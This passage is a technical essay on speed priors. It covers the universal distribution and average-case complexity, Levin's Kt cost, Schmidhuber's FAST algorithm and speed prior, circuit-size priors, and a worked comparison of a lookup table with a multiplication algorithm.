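where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, in a prefix-free code. It extends the idea of Solomonoff's prior to inputs, so inputs with short descriptions are the likely ones. Li and Vitanyi prove that if inputs follow this distribution, the average running time of any algorithm that always halts is of the same order as its worst-case running time.

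The proof starts from a short description of a slow input. The phrase "the first input of length $n$ with the longest running time" identifies one input completely, even if that input looks like a patternless string of a million bits. Running the algorithm on all inputs of length $n$ and comparing the running times will find it.

A second distribution, $P$, takes all the probability the universal distribution gives to inputs of length $n$ and puts it on that one input. A program can approximate $P$ from below, and the universal distribution dominates every distribution of this kind, so there is a constant $c$ with $c\,m(x) \ge P(x)$ for every $x$. The slow input therefore has at least a fraction $1/c$ of the probability at its length, and the average is at least $T(n)/c$. The constant depends on the algorithm but not on $n$. The blog Computational Complexity (2004) explains the intuition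 that if there are few worst-case inputs, they have short descriptions and so carry more weight.

A sorted list has a short description, so it has a high universal probability. Quicksort's average time under the universal distribution is therefore proportional to $n^2$ instead of $n \log n$.

The constant can be enormous, because it is roughly 2 to the power of the length of a program that describes $P$, and the program in the proof has to include the algorithm itself. For a 20-bit algorithm, the proof guarantees only that the average is at least about a millionth of the worst case, and counting the code for the search makes that fraction even smaller. For a 100-bit algorithm, the fraction falls to about one in $10^{30}$. The guarantee is therefore of little use when a prior compares two particular programs on inputs of limited size.

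Bogdanov and Trevisan apply a version of the argument to wrong answers. Suppose a polynomial-time program answers a yes-or-no question, and under the universal distribution its chance of error on inputs of length $n$ is at most $1/n^3$. Suppose also that some slower program always answers the question correctly. If the fast program gets any input of length $n$ wrong, a search can find the first one. That input has a description of only about $\log n + 2\log\log n$ bits, so for large $n$ its probability is greater than $1/n^3$, which contradicts the bound on the chance of error. The fast program therefore makes no errors beyond some length. A finite table can correct its errors on shorter inputs, which gives a polynomial-time program that is right on every input.

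### Why this does not cover ordinary training data

The universal distribution is not computable, so no program can generate training examples from it. The first of the slowest inputs has a short description, but finding it from that description requires running the algorithm on all $2^n$ inputs. A simulator or a person collecting data does not do this search and may never come across that input. If the distribution is a finite training set, every input outside the set has probability zero, so the time a program takes on those inputs does not affect the average.

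Theorists call a distribution malign for a class of algorithms if it makes their average-case times as bad as their worst-case times, up to a constant factor. Miltersen (1990) proved in *The Complexity of Malign Ensembles* that no distribution computable in polynomial time is malign for the class of algorithms that take more than linear time. The theorem therefore has no general counterpart for distributions that are easy to compute.

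Li and Vitanyi still think the universal distribution is a better guide to practice than the uniform one, because inputs drawn from a computable distribution $P$ usually have similar probabilities under $P$ and the universal distribution. For any $k$, the chance of drawing an input whose universal probability is more than $k$ times its probability under $P$ is at most $1/k$.

This argument is reasonable for typical inputs, but the slow inputs can be among the exceptions. Quicksort is slow on sorted lists, and a long sorted list is far less likely under the uniform distribution than under the universal one. Whether averaging protects against slow inputs therefore depends on the distribution used.

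### How slow one input can be

For any distribution over inputs, if the mean is $A$ steps, an input of probability $P(x)$ can take at most $A/P(x)$ steps, because a longer run would by itself raise the mean above $A$. In the second example above, the mean was 19.99 steps and each input had a probability of 1/1,000, so none could take more than 19,990 steps. The hard input took about half that. The limit is weak for rare inputs, and there is none for inputs of probability zero.

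A stronger limit applies to algorithms that are fast on average under every distribution an efficient program can sample from. Here "fast on average" means polynomial time in Levin's sense. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, show, under an assumption explained below, that this is equivalent to a bound on every single input. For every polynomial $p$, the time on input $x$ is at most

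$$2^{O(K^p(x) - K(x) + \log|x|)},$$

where $K^p(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $p(|x|)$ steps. The difference $K^p(x) - K(x)$ is the computational depth of $x$, the number of extra bits needed for a description that a computer can unpack quickly.

A string of zeros has a short description that is also quick to unpack, so its depth is small. A record of coin tosses is usually shallow too, because its shortest description is about as long as the record itself, and copying the record out is quick. An algorithm that meets the condition has to run in polynomial time on both kinds of input. It can take exponential time only on deep inputs, whose short descriptions all take very long to unpack. The first slowest input in Li and Vitanyi's proof can be deep.

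*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) sketches a proof of a closely related bound, and its main step also works here. The proof uses a distribution that gives each input $x$ a weight of about $2^{-K^p(x)}$. We group the inputs of length $n$ so that every $x$ in a group takes about $2^i$ steps and has $K^p(x) = j$. If a group has about $2^r$ members, its total weight is about $2^{r-j}$. For the average to stay low, the running time $2^i$ cannot be much more than a fixed power of $2^{j-r}$.

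A program can also list the members of the group and pick out any one by its number, which takes about $r$ bits. So $K(x)$ is at most about $r$, and $j - r$ is at most about $K^p(x) - K(x)$. The bound combines two cases, since slow inputs must either be few, which gives them short descriptions, or have no short description that runs quickly, which gives them little weight.

The remaining step is to show that this kind of distribution covers every distribution that efficient programs can sample. For this to hold, any string that such a program produces with high probability must have a short description that is quick to unpack. Antunes and Fortnow could prove this only by assuming that some problems solvable in exponential time need very large circuits, even if the circuits have special gates for certain hard problems. In *Worst-Case Running Times for Average-Case Algorithms* (2009), they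 assume instead that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved with subexponential memory.

Lu and Oliveira present a version that needs no unproved assumption. It changes the measure of description length by giving the program a long string of random bits that do not count towards its length. The new measure, $\mathrm{pK}^t(x)$, is the smallest number of bits such that, for at least two thirds of the random strings, some program of at most that length can use the string to print $x$ within $t$ steps. If a sampler that takes $T$ steps outputs $x$ with probability $\delta$, then $\mathrm{pK}^t(x)$ is at most about $\log(1/\delta)$ plus a multiple of $\log T$, for some $t$ polynomial in $T$. For an output with a probability of one in a million, this bound is about 20 bits plus the second term. The equivalence holds with $\mathrm{pK}^p(x)$ in place of $K^p(x)$ for any problem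 that is easy on average under every distribution an efficient program can sample from.

An average-case prior usually assumes only one input distribution, so the program it selects need not satisfy either version of the bound. The program may be fast on the expected inputs and extremely slow on shallow inputs that another efficient sampler would often produce.

### The gap between average and worst for whole classes of problems

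A program's average and worst-case costs can differ greatly even if another program for the same problem is fast on every input. Complexity theorists also ask whether a whole class of problems could be easy on average and still hard in the worst case. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (October 2026), Goldberg, Hu and colleagues showed that for one important class, this question is equivalent to one about time-bounded description length.

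The polynomial hierarchy includes all problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, and also harder ones with a fixed number of alternating conditions, such as "there is a move such that for every reply there is a winning move". In 2021, Hirahara proved that if every problem in the hierarchy has an algorithm that is fast on average under every distribution an efficient program can sample, then every problem in it also has an algorithm that takes at most $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps on every input of length $n$. This bound is less than exponential but far from polynomial.

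Goldberg and colleagues consider two tasks of telling strings apart by their description lengths. In both, some strings have a program of at most $s$ bits that prints them within $t$ steps. The others have no program of that length, or even slightly longer, that prints them within a larger time limit. This larger limit is a polynomial in $t$ in the standard task, and $t$ plus a polynomial in the length of the string in the mild task.

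For example, suppose a string has 1,000 bits, $t$ is one billion steps, and the polynomials are squares. The larger limit is then $10^{18}$ steps in the standard task but only 1.001 billion in the mild one. If the shortest suitable program for the string needs a trillion steps, the standard task excludes the string. The mild task is harder because it includes the string and requires the algorithm to determine that the program is too slow.

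The theorem allows the programs that print the strings to call a subroutine for a problem in the hierarchy. The standard task then has a fast randomised algorithm exactly when the whole hierarchy is easy on average, and the mild task has one exactly when the whole hierarchy is easy in the worst case. So proving that average-case ease implies worst-case ease is equivalent to proving that a fast randomised algorithm for the standard task would yield one for the mild task.

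This proof also uses computational depth. Goldberg and colleagues use a fast algorithm for the standard task to build an algorithm for problems in the hierarchy. Its running time on input $x$ is roughly 2 to the power of a version of the depth of $x$. Most strings are shallow, as records of coin tosses are, so the algorithm is fast on most inputs, but it can still take exponential time on a deep one.

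Goldberg and colleagues also found an obstacle to closing the gap. Many proofs in complexity theory still work if every program can call the same extra subroutine, however powerful. But there is a subroutine that makes the standard task easy while the mild task stays hard. A proof that average-case ease implies worst-case ease must therefore use a technique that fails when such subroutines are added.

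## Setting the rate between running time and program length

Once each program has a single running time, the prior still needs a rate for converting steps into bits of program length. At a low rate, a lookup table almost never saves enough steps to offset the length of its stored answers, while a high rate can favour a table that saves only a few steps.

### Running time without length

Hubinger objects to using running time by itself because unexecuted code lets infinitely many programs share one running time. This objection fails on a machine where unread code doesn't count as part of the program, such as the monotone Turing machine that Filan and colleagues use. It reads its program from a one-way tape, and only the bits it has read by the time it prints the output belong to the program. Reading a bit takes at least one step, so a program that finishes in $t$ steps has at most $t$ bits,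 and only finitely many programs are that short.

If the weight depends only on running time, it has to fall steeply with time. A large share of the $2^t$ strings of $t$ bits could be programs that finish as soon as the machine has read them, so a weight of $1/t$ for each program could give an infinite sum. With a weight of $2^{-t}$, the sum is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, because a program's length $|p|$ is never more than its running time $t$, and so $2^{-t}$ is at most $2^{-|p|}$. But each extra step then halves the weight, as an extra bit of length does under a weight of $2^{-|p|}$, and a program that runs for a million steps gets a weight of $2^{-1,000,000}$. If we want time to matter less, we need a separate penalty on length to keep the sum finite.

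### How fast a circuit's weight has to fall

A circuit's size includes every gate, whether or not it affects the output. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argues that this makes the number of gates a kind of description length, so circuit size can serve as a prior without a separate penalty on length. It can, but halving the weight for each extra gate, as a simplicity prior does for each extra bit, is not a large enough penalty.

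A gate takes more than one bit to describe, as in the counting argument behind Shannon's bound. Naming its two inputs in a circuit of $s$ gates takes about $2 \log s$ bits, although about half of this is redundant because we can number the same gates in many different orders. Beame's *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity* (2008) shows that circuits of $s$ gates compute at most $(64es)^{s+1}$ different functions, where $e$ is about 2.718 and $s$ exceeds the number of input bits by at least two. This bound grows roughly as $2^{s \log s}$. For 100 gates it is about $2^{1,423}$, or 14 bits per gate. If each circuit had a weight of $2^{-s}$, the total weight of circuits with $s$ gates would grow without limit as $s$ increases, and the sum over all sizes would be infinite.

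We could make the sum finite by giving weight to functions instead of circuits, and counting each function once, by its smallest circuit. A function of 20 input bits is a table of 1,048,576 one-bit answers, so there are $2^{1,048,576}$ such functions. None needs more than about 160,000 gates, so with a weight of $2^{-s}$ each, they total at least $2^{888,576}$ before we scale the sum to 1. Beame's bound implies that the functions that need at most 30,000 gates contribute less than $2^{670,000}$. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to functions with little or no pattern. Each of them has far less weight than any simple function, but there are so many that the averaged prediction for most unseen inputs would be little better than chance.

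Wyeth and Sturtivant avoid this by choosing the size first. A circuit has $g$ gates with probability $2^{-(g+1)}$, and all circuits of that size share the probability equally. For 20 input bits and ten gates, their bound on the number of circuits is about $2^{97}$, so each circuit has a weight of at least about $2^{-108}$, or about 11 bits per gate instead of one. Half the total weight goes to circuits with no gates, which return one of the input bits.

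We could replace the probabilities $2^{-(g+1)}$ with any others that sum to 1 and still have a prior. Hubinger suggests that circuit size has no rate to tune. This is true if we only want to select one circuit that fits all the data, because any weight that falls with size selects the smallest. But if we average the predictions of many circuits, the larger ones have less influence the faster the weight falls.

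A circuit-size prior also heavily penalises long computations. Beame describes a general way to turn $T$ steps of a Turing machine into a circuit of about $T \log T$ gates, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, a million steps need around 20 million gates, and the prior's weight falls faster than exponentially in the number of gates. Some long-running programs have much smaller circuits, but if a function has no such circuit, the prior in effect penalises every step.

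### Levin's Kt cost and the FAST algorithm

Levin's measure treats time much more gently. If a program $p$ prints $x$ in $t$ steps, its Kt cost is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of $t$. The Kt complexity of $x$ is the lowest cost of any program that prints it:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,|p| + \log t(p,x)\,\}.$$

Doubling the running time therefore adds the same penalty as one extra bit of program length. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives a current version, which rounds $\log t$ up to a whole number and lets the program receive another string $y$ without counting its length. In our setting, $y$ could be the input and $x$ the answer.

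The penalty is small for most programs that anyone could run. Ozelim and Zenil calculated weights with and without it for a tiny computer. Each instruction on that computer adds about 2.6 bits of length. Running for the full 1,024 steps allowed adds 10 bits, slightly less than four extra instructions would add.

The logarithm makes sense if we imagine searching for a program that prints $x$ by trying every candidate. One more bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and doubling the running time doubles the time for each trial. Finding a program of length $|p|$ that runs for $t$ steps therefore takes about $2^{|p|} \times t$ steps, and the logarithm of this is $|p| + \log t$, the quantity that Kt minimises.

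Schmidhuber adapted Levin's search procedure into an algorithm called FAST, which prints everything that any program can compute instead of searching for a particular target. In phase $i$, FAST runs every program $p$ of up to $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. The table gives the number of steps for each program in the first four phases.

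| Phase | 1-bit program | 2-bit program | 3-bit program | 4-bit program | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 64 |

There are two 1-bit programs, four 2-bit programs and so on, so every length gets the same total time within a phase. Each phase restarts all the programs from the beginning. This wastes little time, because for large $k$ the first $k$ phases together take only about twice as long as phase $k$ alone.

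A program finishes in the first phase whose number is at least its Kt cost. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes in phase 30, because phase 29 gives it only 512 steps and phase 30 gives it 1,024. A 10-bit program that needs a million steps also finishes in phase 30, because a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times as many steps in the same phase.

Schmidhuber shows that FAST prints every string as quickly as the fastest program $p$ for it, up to a constant factor. The factor is about $2^{|p|+1}$, or about $2^{101}$ for a 100-bit program. FAST also doesn't mark which output we want, so using it as a search requires a way to recognise the right one, such as checking it against the data.

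### Schmidhuber's postulate

Schmidhuber turned FAST into a prior by assuming that whatever generated the data had limited computing resources. (He was thinking of the history of the universe.) Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so he gives it half the probability. Filan and colleagues call the result $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$:

$$S_{\mathrm{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

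The inner sum is over the programs that print a string beginning with $x$ in phase $i$. It is Solomonoff's sum truncated at phase $i$, and it approaches $M(x)$ as $i$ grows. Schmidhuber's speed prior is therefore a weighted average of these truncated sums, with less weight on later phases.

Schmidhuber derived the halving from a postulate about the strings that no program can compute within time $t$. In 2000 he required their total prior probability to be inversely proportional to $t$. In *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003), he required only that it be at most inversely proportional to $t$. For example, the strings that no program can compute within a million steps together get a probability on the order of a millionth under the 2000 version, and at most on that order under the 2003 version.

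The two versions constrain the rate differently. Suppose we weight each program by $2^{-|p|}$ divided by some power of its running time. Only dividing by $t$ satisfies both versions. Dividing by $\sqrt{t}$ violates both. No program can print $t+1$ zeros within $t$ steps, but a short program can print them at a steady pace, so the weight of that string would fall only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Dividing by $t^2$ satisfies the 2003 version but not the 2000 version, because the total probability is then at most $1/t^2$.

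Neither version fixes the penalty on length. Filan and colleagues define a second prior, based directly on the Kt cost, and they rewrite Schmidhuber's in a similar form:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{\mathrm{Fast}}(x) \asymp \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The symbol $\asymp$ means equality up to a constant factor. The proof that $S_{Kt}$ satisfies the 2003 postulate is short. If no program can print a string within $t$ steps, every program $p$ that prints it has a weight of less than $2^{-|p|}/t$. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all such programs sum to at most $1/t$.

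$S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ penalises length twice, as we can see from GUESS, an algorithm that samples from it. GUESS tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes $i$ tosses, the time budget is $2^i$ steps. GUESS then runs a program, tossing the coin to generate each bit when the program needs it and halving the budget each time. A program of $L$ bits that needs $t$ steps must therefore start with a budget of about $2^L t$, which has a probability of about $2^{-L}/t$. The coin must also produce the right $L$ bits, which has a probability of $2^{-L}$, so the combined probability is about $2^{-2L}/t$. Without the halving, length is penalised only once, and the algorithm samples from $S_{Kt}$ up to a constant factor.

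Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe the double penalty by imagining a monkey at a keyboard that has to type the maximum running time before the program. They still use Schmidhuber's prior in its original form.

### How much time a stored bit has to save

We can now calculate when storing answers is worth the extra length. Suppose the algorithm has $L$ bits and takes $t$ steps, and a version with stored answers has $L + k$ bits and takes $t'$ steps. Under $S_{Kt}$, the longer version has more weight if

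$$\frac{2^{-(L+k)}}{t'} > \frac{2^{-L}}{t}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \frac{t}{t'} > 2^{k}.$$

Under $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, the exponents double and the speed-up has to exceed $4^k$. The table compares these priors with two other ways of penalising time and with a simplicity prior.

| Penalty | Cost of a program | When ten stored bits are worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ | $2\lvert p\rvert + \log t$ | More than 1,048,576 times faster |
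| $S_{Kt}$ | $\lvert p\rvert + \log t$ | More than 1,024 times faster |
| One bit per step | $\lvert p\rvert + t$ | More than ten steps saved |
| Time limit of $T$ steps | $\lvert p\rvert$, if $t \le T$ | Only if the shorter program exceeds $T$ |
| Simplicity prior | $\lvert p\rvert$ | Never |

More generally, we can use a cost of $|p| + \beta \log t$ for any positive $\beta$. Then $k$ stored bits are worth adding if they speed the program up by a factor of more than $2^{k/\beta}$. $S_{Kt}$ has $\beta = 1$, and $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ ranks single programs in the same order as $\beta = 1/2$. With $\beta = 10$, a program only has to run twice as fast to make up for ten stored bits.

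Storing data can cut a program's running time of $t$ steps by a factor of at most $t$, which limits how much is worth storing. For a program that takes a trillion steps, storing more than about 40 bits can't increase its prior weight under $S_{Kt}$, and the limit under $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ is about 20 bits.

Suppose a program needs a 40-bit number that passes some test, and the only way to find one is to try up to $2^{40}$ candidates at one step each. Storing the number adds 40 bits to the program and removes the search. $S_{Kt}$ gives the two versions roughly equal weight, while $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ favours the search by a factor of about $2^{40}$. A penalty of one bit per step strongly favours storage, because the 40 extra bits save about a trillion steps.

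In sequence prediction, a table saves even less because a program has to print the whole sequence. Suppose a rule prints a sequence of a million bits in a trillion steps. A table needs at least a million steps to print the same sequence, so it is at most a million times faster. That speedup offsets 20 extra bits of program length under $S_{Kt}$ and ten under $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, but the table needs about a million extra bits.

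Under $S_{Kt}$, a table of $n$ bits beats a rule of $L$ bits only if the rule takes more than about $n \times 2^{n-L}$ steps. For a 100-bit table and a 20-bit rule, the threshold is about $10^{26}$ steps. The calculation is different for a program that answers one question at a time, because a table can go straight to the entry it needs without printing the rest.

### Penalties per step and fixed time limits

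A penalty linear in running time can favour a lookup table even in sequence prediction. Suppose a 100-bit rule takes ten steps per symbol and a table takes two, one to read the symbol and one to print it. At one bit per step, the totals for a million symbols are 10,000,100 bits for the rule and 3,000,000 for the table, which has a million bits of length and takes two million steps. The linear penalty favours the table here at any rate above about an eighth of a bit per step. Kt favours the rule, whose total is 123 bits, compared with 1,000,021 for the table.

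The logarithmic penalty is also less sensitive to the choice of machine. If we switch to a machine that takes ten times as many steps for everything, every program's Kt score rises by 3.3 bits and their order stays the same. Under a linear penalty, the switch has the same effect as multiplying the penalty per step by ten. If the new machine instead takes the square of the number of steps, a million-step program's Kt score rises by 20 bits, which could change the order of two programs that were close. Under a linear penalty of one bit per step, the same program's time penalty rises from a million bits to a trillion.

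A third option is to set a time limit. Every program that finishes within $T$ steps gets a weight of $2^{-|p|}$, and every other program gets none. Running time within the limit doesn't affect the weight, so the prior favours a table only if every shorter program that fits the data is too slow. For the table of eight answers in the first section, a worst-case limit of eight steps allows the rule, which the prior then favours by 30 bits. A limit of seven excludes the rule, and the prior would then favour the table however many bits the table needed.

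The choice of time limit is therefore critical. *On the existence of strong proof complexity generators* (2022) uses Levin's measure instead of a time limit because the measure does not require fixing the time in advance. Filan and colleagues make a similar point about a predictor that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which limits both running time and the amount of program the machine may read. If the time limit is polynomial and the reading limit is logarithmic, the predictor runs in polynomial time. But its guarantee covers only data sources within those limits, so a source that needs $n^4$ steps falls outside a limit of $n^3$. $S_{Kt}$ covers every polynomial time limit at once, but nobody can compute it in polynomial time.

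A time limit doesn't always make the probabilities easy to compute. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) explains that, roughly speaking, an efficient method for computing the probabilities in a time-bounded universal distribution exists only if one-way functions do not. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes they exist. The paper's learning method avoids the problem by drawing approximate samples from the distribution instead of computing the probabilities.

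We can also limit the total time and divide it among the programs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes an approximation to Solomonoff's prior that gives each program prefix of $n$ bits a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the total time. With a budget of a billion steps, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps and a 20-bit program about a thousand. Like a single phase of FAST, this in effect limits a program's Kt value instead of its running time. Among the programs that finish, the weight depends only on length.

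### From weights to probabilities

We predict the next bit of a sequence $x$ by comparing the prior's values for the two possible continuations, $x0$ and $x1$. Under an ordinary probability distribution, these values add up to the value for $x$. Under Solomonoff's prior and both speed priors, they can add up to less, which makes these priors semimeasures. Some weight disappears because certain programs print $x$ and then nothing more. Speed priors lose more because every program takes longer to print $x0$ or $x1$ than to print $x$, so a program's weight falls with each symbol it prints.

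Suppose a prior gives 0.5 to $x$, 0.3 to $x0$ and 0.1 to $x1$. Dividing the last two values by the first gives a probability of 0.6 that the next bit is 0 and 0.2 that it is 1, leaving 0.2 unassigned. Normalising divides them instead by their sum, 0.4, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The more probable bit is the same either way, so normalising doesn't affect a predictor that always chooses it.

Normalisation can matter for the probabilities themselves. On a sequence that is computable as a whole, Solomonoff's probabilities for the correct next bit quickly approach 1 even without normalisation. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) studies sequences in which only some bits follow a rule, such as one where every even bit copies the odd bit before it and the odd bits can be anything. Its bounds on how fast the probabilities converge on the predictable bits use normalised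 probabilities, and the paper emphasises in a note that normalisation matters here.

### How many errors the priors allow

A predictor that always chooses the more probable bit can make only a limited number of errors if a short, fast program generates the sequence. The values of the two continuations add up to at most the value for $x$, so when the predictor is wrong, the continuation that occurs has at most half of it. After $E$ errors, the prior's value for the sequence is at most $2^{-E}$. But the value can never fall below the weight of the program that generates the sequence. Under $S_{Kt}$, this gives

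$$2^{-E} \ge \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E \le |p| + \log t.$$

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $n^2$ steps. Over the first million bits, a predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ makes at most 139 errors. The limit is 239 with $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, which counts program length twice, and 100 with Solomonoff's prior, however long the sequence. Penalising time therefore raises the limit by 39 for the first million bits, and by about two more each time the sequence doubles in length.

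Filan and colleagues prove a bound that also covers data with randomness in them. Their predictor makes a choice at each step and incurs a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every error. They compare its total expected loss over $n$ steps with $L$, the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The data source has to be estimable in polynomial time, meaning that a program can compute the probability of any string in polynomial time, up to a constant factor. For $S_{Kt}$, the excess loss is at most

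$$2D + 2\sqrt{LD}, \qquad \text{where } D = O(\log n).$$

Here $D$ is the relative entropy between the true distribution and the prior, a measure of how much less probability the prior gives to typical data than the true distribution does. It depends on the source as well as on $n$. Suppose $D$ is 100 and the source is a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Over a million tosses, a predictor that knows the bias is wrong about 100,000 times. Under the bound, the $S_{Kt}$ predictor makes at most about 6,500 more errors, or fewer than one for every 150 tosses. For a source with no randomness and the same $D$, $L$ is zero and the predictor makes at most 200 extra errors.

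The proof relies on a way of encoding random data. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible strings, giving each string $x$ a section whose width is its true probability, $\mu(x)$. A binary fraction that identifies a point in the section needs about $-\log \mu(x)$ bits. A program containing this fraction and a method for computing the probabilities can print $x$ in polynomial time. Its weight under $S_{Kt}$ is then at least $\mu(x)$ divided by a polynomial, and taking logarithms reduces that polynomial to a multiple of $\log n$.

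### Noisy data and Schmidhuber's prior

The same proof doesn't work for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, because the double penalty on length squares the probability. The prior's value is then at least $\mu(x)^2$ divided by a polynomial, which adds the entropy of the data to the bound on $D$. This entropy can grow in proportion to $n$ for a random source, but it is zero for a deterministic one. In the deterministic case, Filan and colleagues prove that the loss is still logarithmic if a program can print the sequence in polynomial time.

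The biased coin has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, or 0.325 in the natural logarithms that the theorem uses. Over a million tosses, this adds about 325,000 to $D$. The bound on extra errors then exceeds one million, the total number of predictions, so it gives no guarantee.

This shows that the proof fails, but not that the predictor does. A rough calculation suggests what could go wrong. If $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ squared the probabilities, a coin with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of heads would look as if it had odds of 81 to 1, and the predictor would give heads a probability of almost 99%. It would still choose heads every time, so it would make no extra wrong guesses. But it would do worse if the right choice depended on the size of the risk, for example if missing a tail were 20 times as bad as missing a head.

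Filan and colleagues suspected in 2016 that the bound they proved for $S_{Kt}$ is false for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ on random data, but they did not settle the question, and it still appears to be open. Schmidhuber claims near-optimal prediction for his prior, but only when the data come from a distribution that the prior dominates. His argument covers, for example, a source that follows his postulate on a different computer, but it does not cover a biased coin.

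### Computing the two priors

The double penalty that causes this proof to fail also makes $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ much easier to compute. To approximate either prior for a string $x$, Filan and colleagues run FAST and add up the weights of the programs that print $x$. They stop when the remaining programs can add only a small fraction of the total.

For $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, the phases after phase $k$ can add at most $2^{-k}$. The prior's value for a string of $n$ bits is at least about $2^{-2n}$, so a little over $2n$ phases are enough. For $S_{Kt}$, the remainder shrinks much more slowly. As many as $2^{k+1}$ programs of $k+1$ bits could finish in $k+1$ steps, and their total weight would be $1/(k+1)$. To make this small compared with a value of about $2^{-n}$, the method needs at least about $2^n$ phases, and the number of steps is exponential in the number of phases.

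The general method therefore takes exponential time for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ and doubly exponential time for $S_{Kt}$. If we ignore smaller factors, for a ten-bit string and an accuracy of 10%, $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ needs 24 phases and fewer than a billion steps, while $S_{Kt}$ needs about 20,000 phases and more than $2^{20,000}$ steps. These figures are for this method, and a faster one may exist.

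No polynomial-time method can approximate either of these priors to any fixed accuracy. If one could, Putnam's construction would give a sequence computable in polynomial time on which the predictor gets every bit wrong, but the predictor should make only a logarithmic number of errors on such a sequence.

Both priors are faster to approximate on easy sequences, meaning those that some program $p$ prints in polynomial time. Approximating $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ along such a sequence takes polynomial time, while approximating $S_{Kt}$ takes time exponential in a polynomial. However, the number of steps for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ includes a factor of about $2^{2|p|}$, where $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits. For a 100-bit program, this factor is $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, so even $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ is far too slow to compute for a program of modest length.

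## Working out whether the table or the algorithm wins

We can tell which of two programs a speed prior favours, even though approximating the whole prior may be impractical, because the comparison depends only on the penalty each program receives. We count the cases the program has to get right, calculate the penalties for a table of that many answers and for the algorithm, and find the number of cases at which the two penalties are equal.

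Let $A$ be the cost of the algorithm and $F$ the fixed cost of the table, such as the instructions for looking up an entry. If every extra answer adds $c$ to the table, the break-even number of cases is

$$m^* = \frac{A - F}{c}.$$

In the doubling example, the rule had 20 bits and the table had 10 bits plus five per answer, so by length they break even at two answers. Under some measures, the table's cost rises by $c$ only when the number of answers doubles. Then

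$$m^* = 2^{(A-F)/c},$$

which can be astronomically large even for a modest algorithm. If the table's cost doesn't grow at all, there may be no break-even point.

The comparison depends on the number of cases on which the program will be judged, which may be far smaller than the number of possible inputs. If a circuit has to give the right temperature for a single day, the smallest one returns a constant. For a week, the smallest may still be a stored list. A circuit that simulates the weather is the smallest only if the record is so long that storing it would take a larger circuit than the simulation does.

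### Multiplying two 8-bit numbers

No published comparison covers all the measures for one task, so the calculation here is our own. The gate counts follow from standard designs, but the program lengths are assumptions.

Two 8-bit numbers can form 65,536 pairs. Each product fits in 16 bits, so the table holds 1,048,576 bits. We allow another 50 bits for the instructions. On a random-access machine, the program takes three steps. It shifts one number, adds the other to form an address, and fetches the product stored there.

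The algorithm is binary long multiplication. For every 1 in the second number, it adds a suitably shifted copy of the first. We assume the machine can add, shift and test numbers but has no multiply instruction. The algorithm runs for eight rounds of five steps, or 40 steps in total, and we allow 200 bits for the program. Neither program's running time depends on the input, so it makes no difference whether we use the average or the worst case.

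A standard circuit for the same method, called an array multiplier, starts with 64 AND gates, one for each pair of input bits. It adds up their outputs with 48 full adders, which add three bits using five gates each, and eight half adders, which add two bits using two gates each. The total is 64 + 240 + 16 = 320 gates. A circuit for a patternless table the same size as the multiplication table needs at least about 47,700 gates, by Frandsen and Miltersen's counting argument.

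The comparison by depth is much closer. The longest path through the array multiplier has 40 gates, because carries have to pass through one row after another. A faster layout first forms the products of single bits, which takes one layer of gates. It then adds the rows three at a time, reducing eight rows to six, then four, three and two, which takes 12 layers. A fast final addition takes ten more, for a total of 23.

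The table can be shallower still. Four layers of gates can check whether all 16 input bits match a particular pair of 8-bit numbers, and 16 more can combine the results for all the pairs. The total of 20 is three fewer than the fast multiplier needs, but careful design could save a few layers in either circuit, so the two are nearly tied. For 16-bit numbers, the same designs need 37 layers for the table and 31 for the multiplier, so a depth penalty favours the algorithm.

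| Measure | Algorithm | Full table | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 200 bits | 1,048,626 bits | Algorithm |
| Random-access time | 40 steps | 3 steps | Table |
| Kt cost | 205 | 1,048,628 | Algorithm |
| Circuit size | 320 gates | At least 47,700 gates | Algorithm |
| Circuit depth | 23 layers | 20 layers | Table, narrowly |

As in the doubling example, whether the table or the algorithm is faster depends on the machine. The algorithm would be faster if the table were stored on a tape, or if the machine could multiply in one step.

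### When only the training examples count

The full table contains the product of every pair, so it is a correct multiplier. A prior that selects a program from training data doesn't require the program to be correct on every pair. If the data contain $m$ products, a table of only those $m$ products fits them perfectly.

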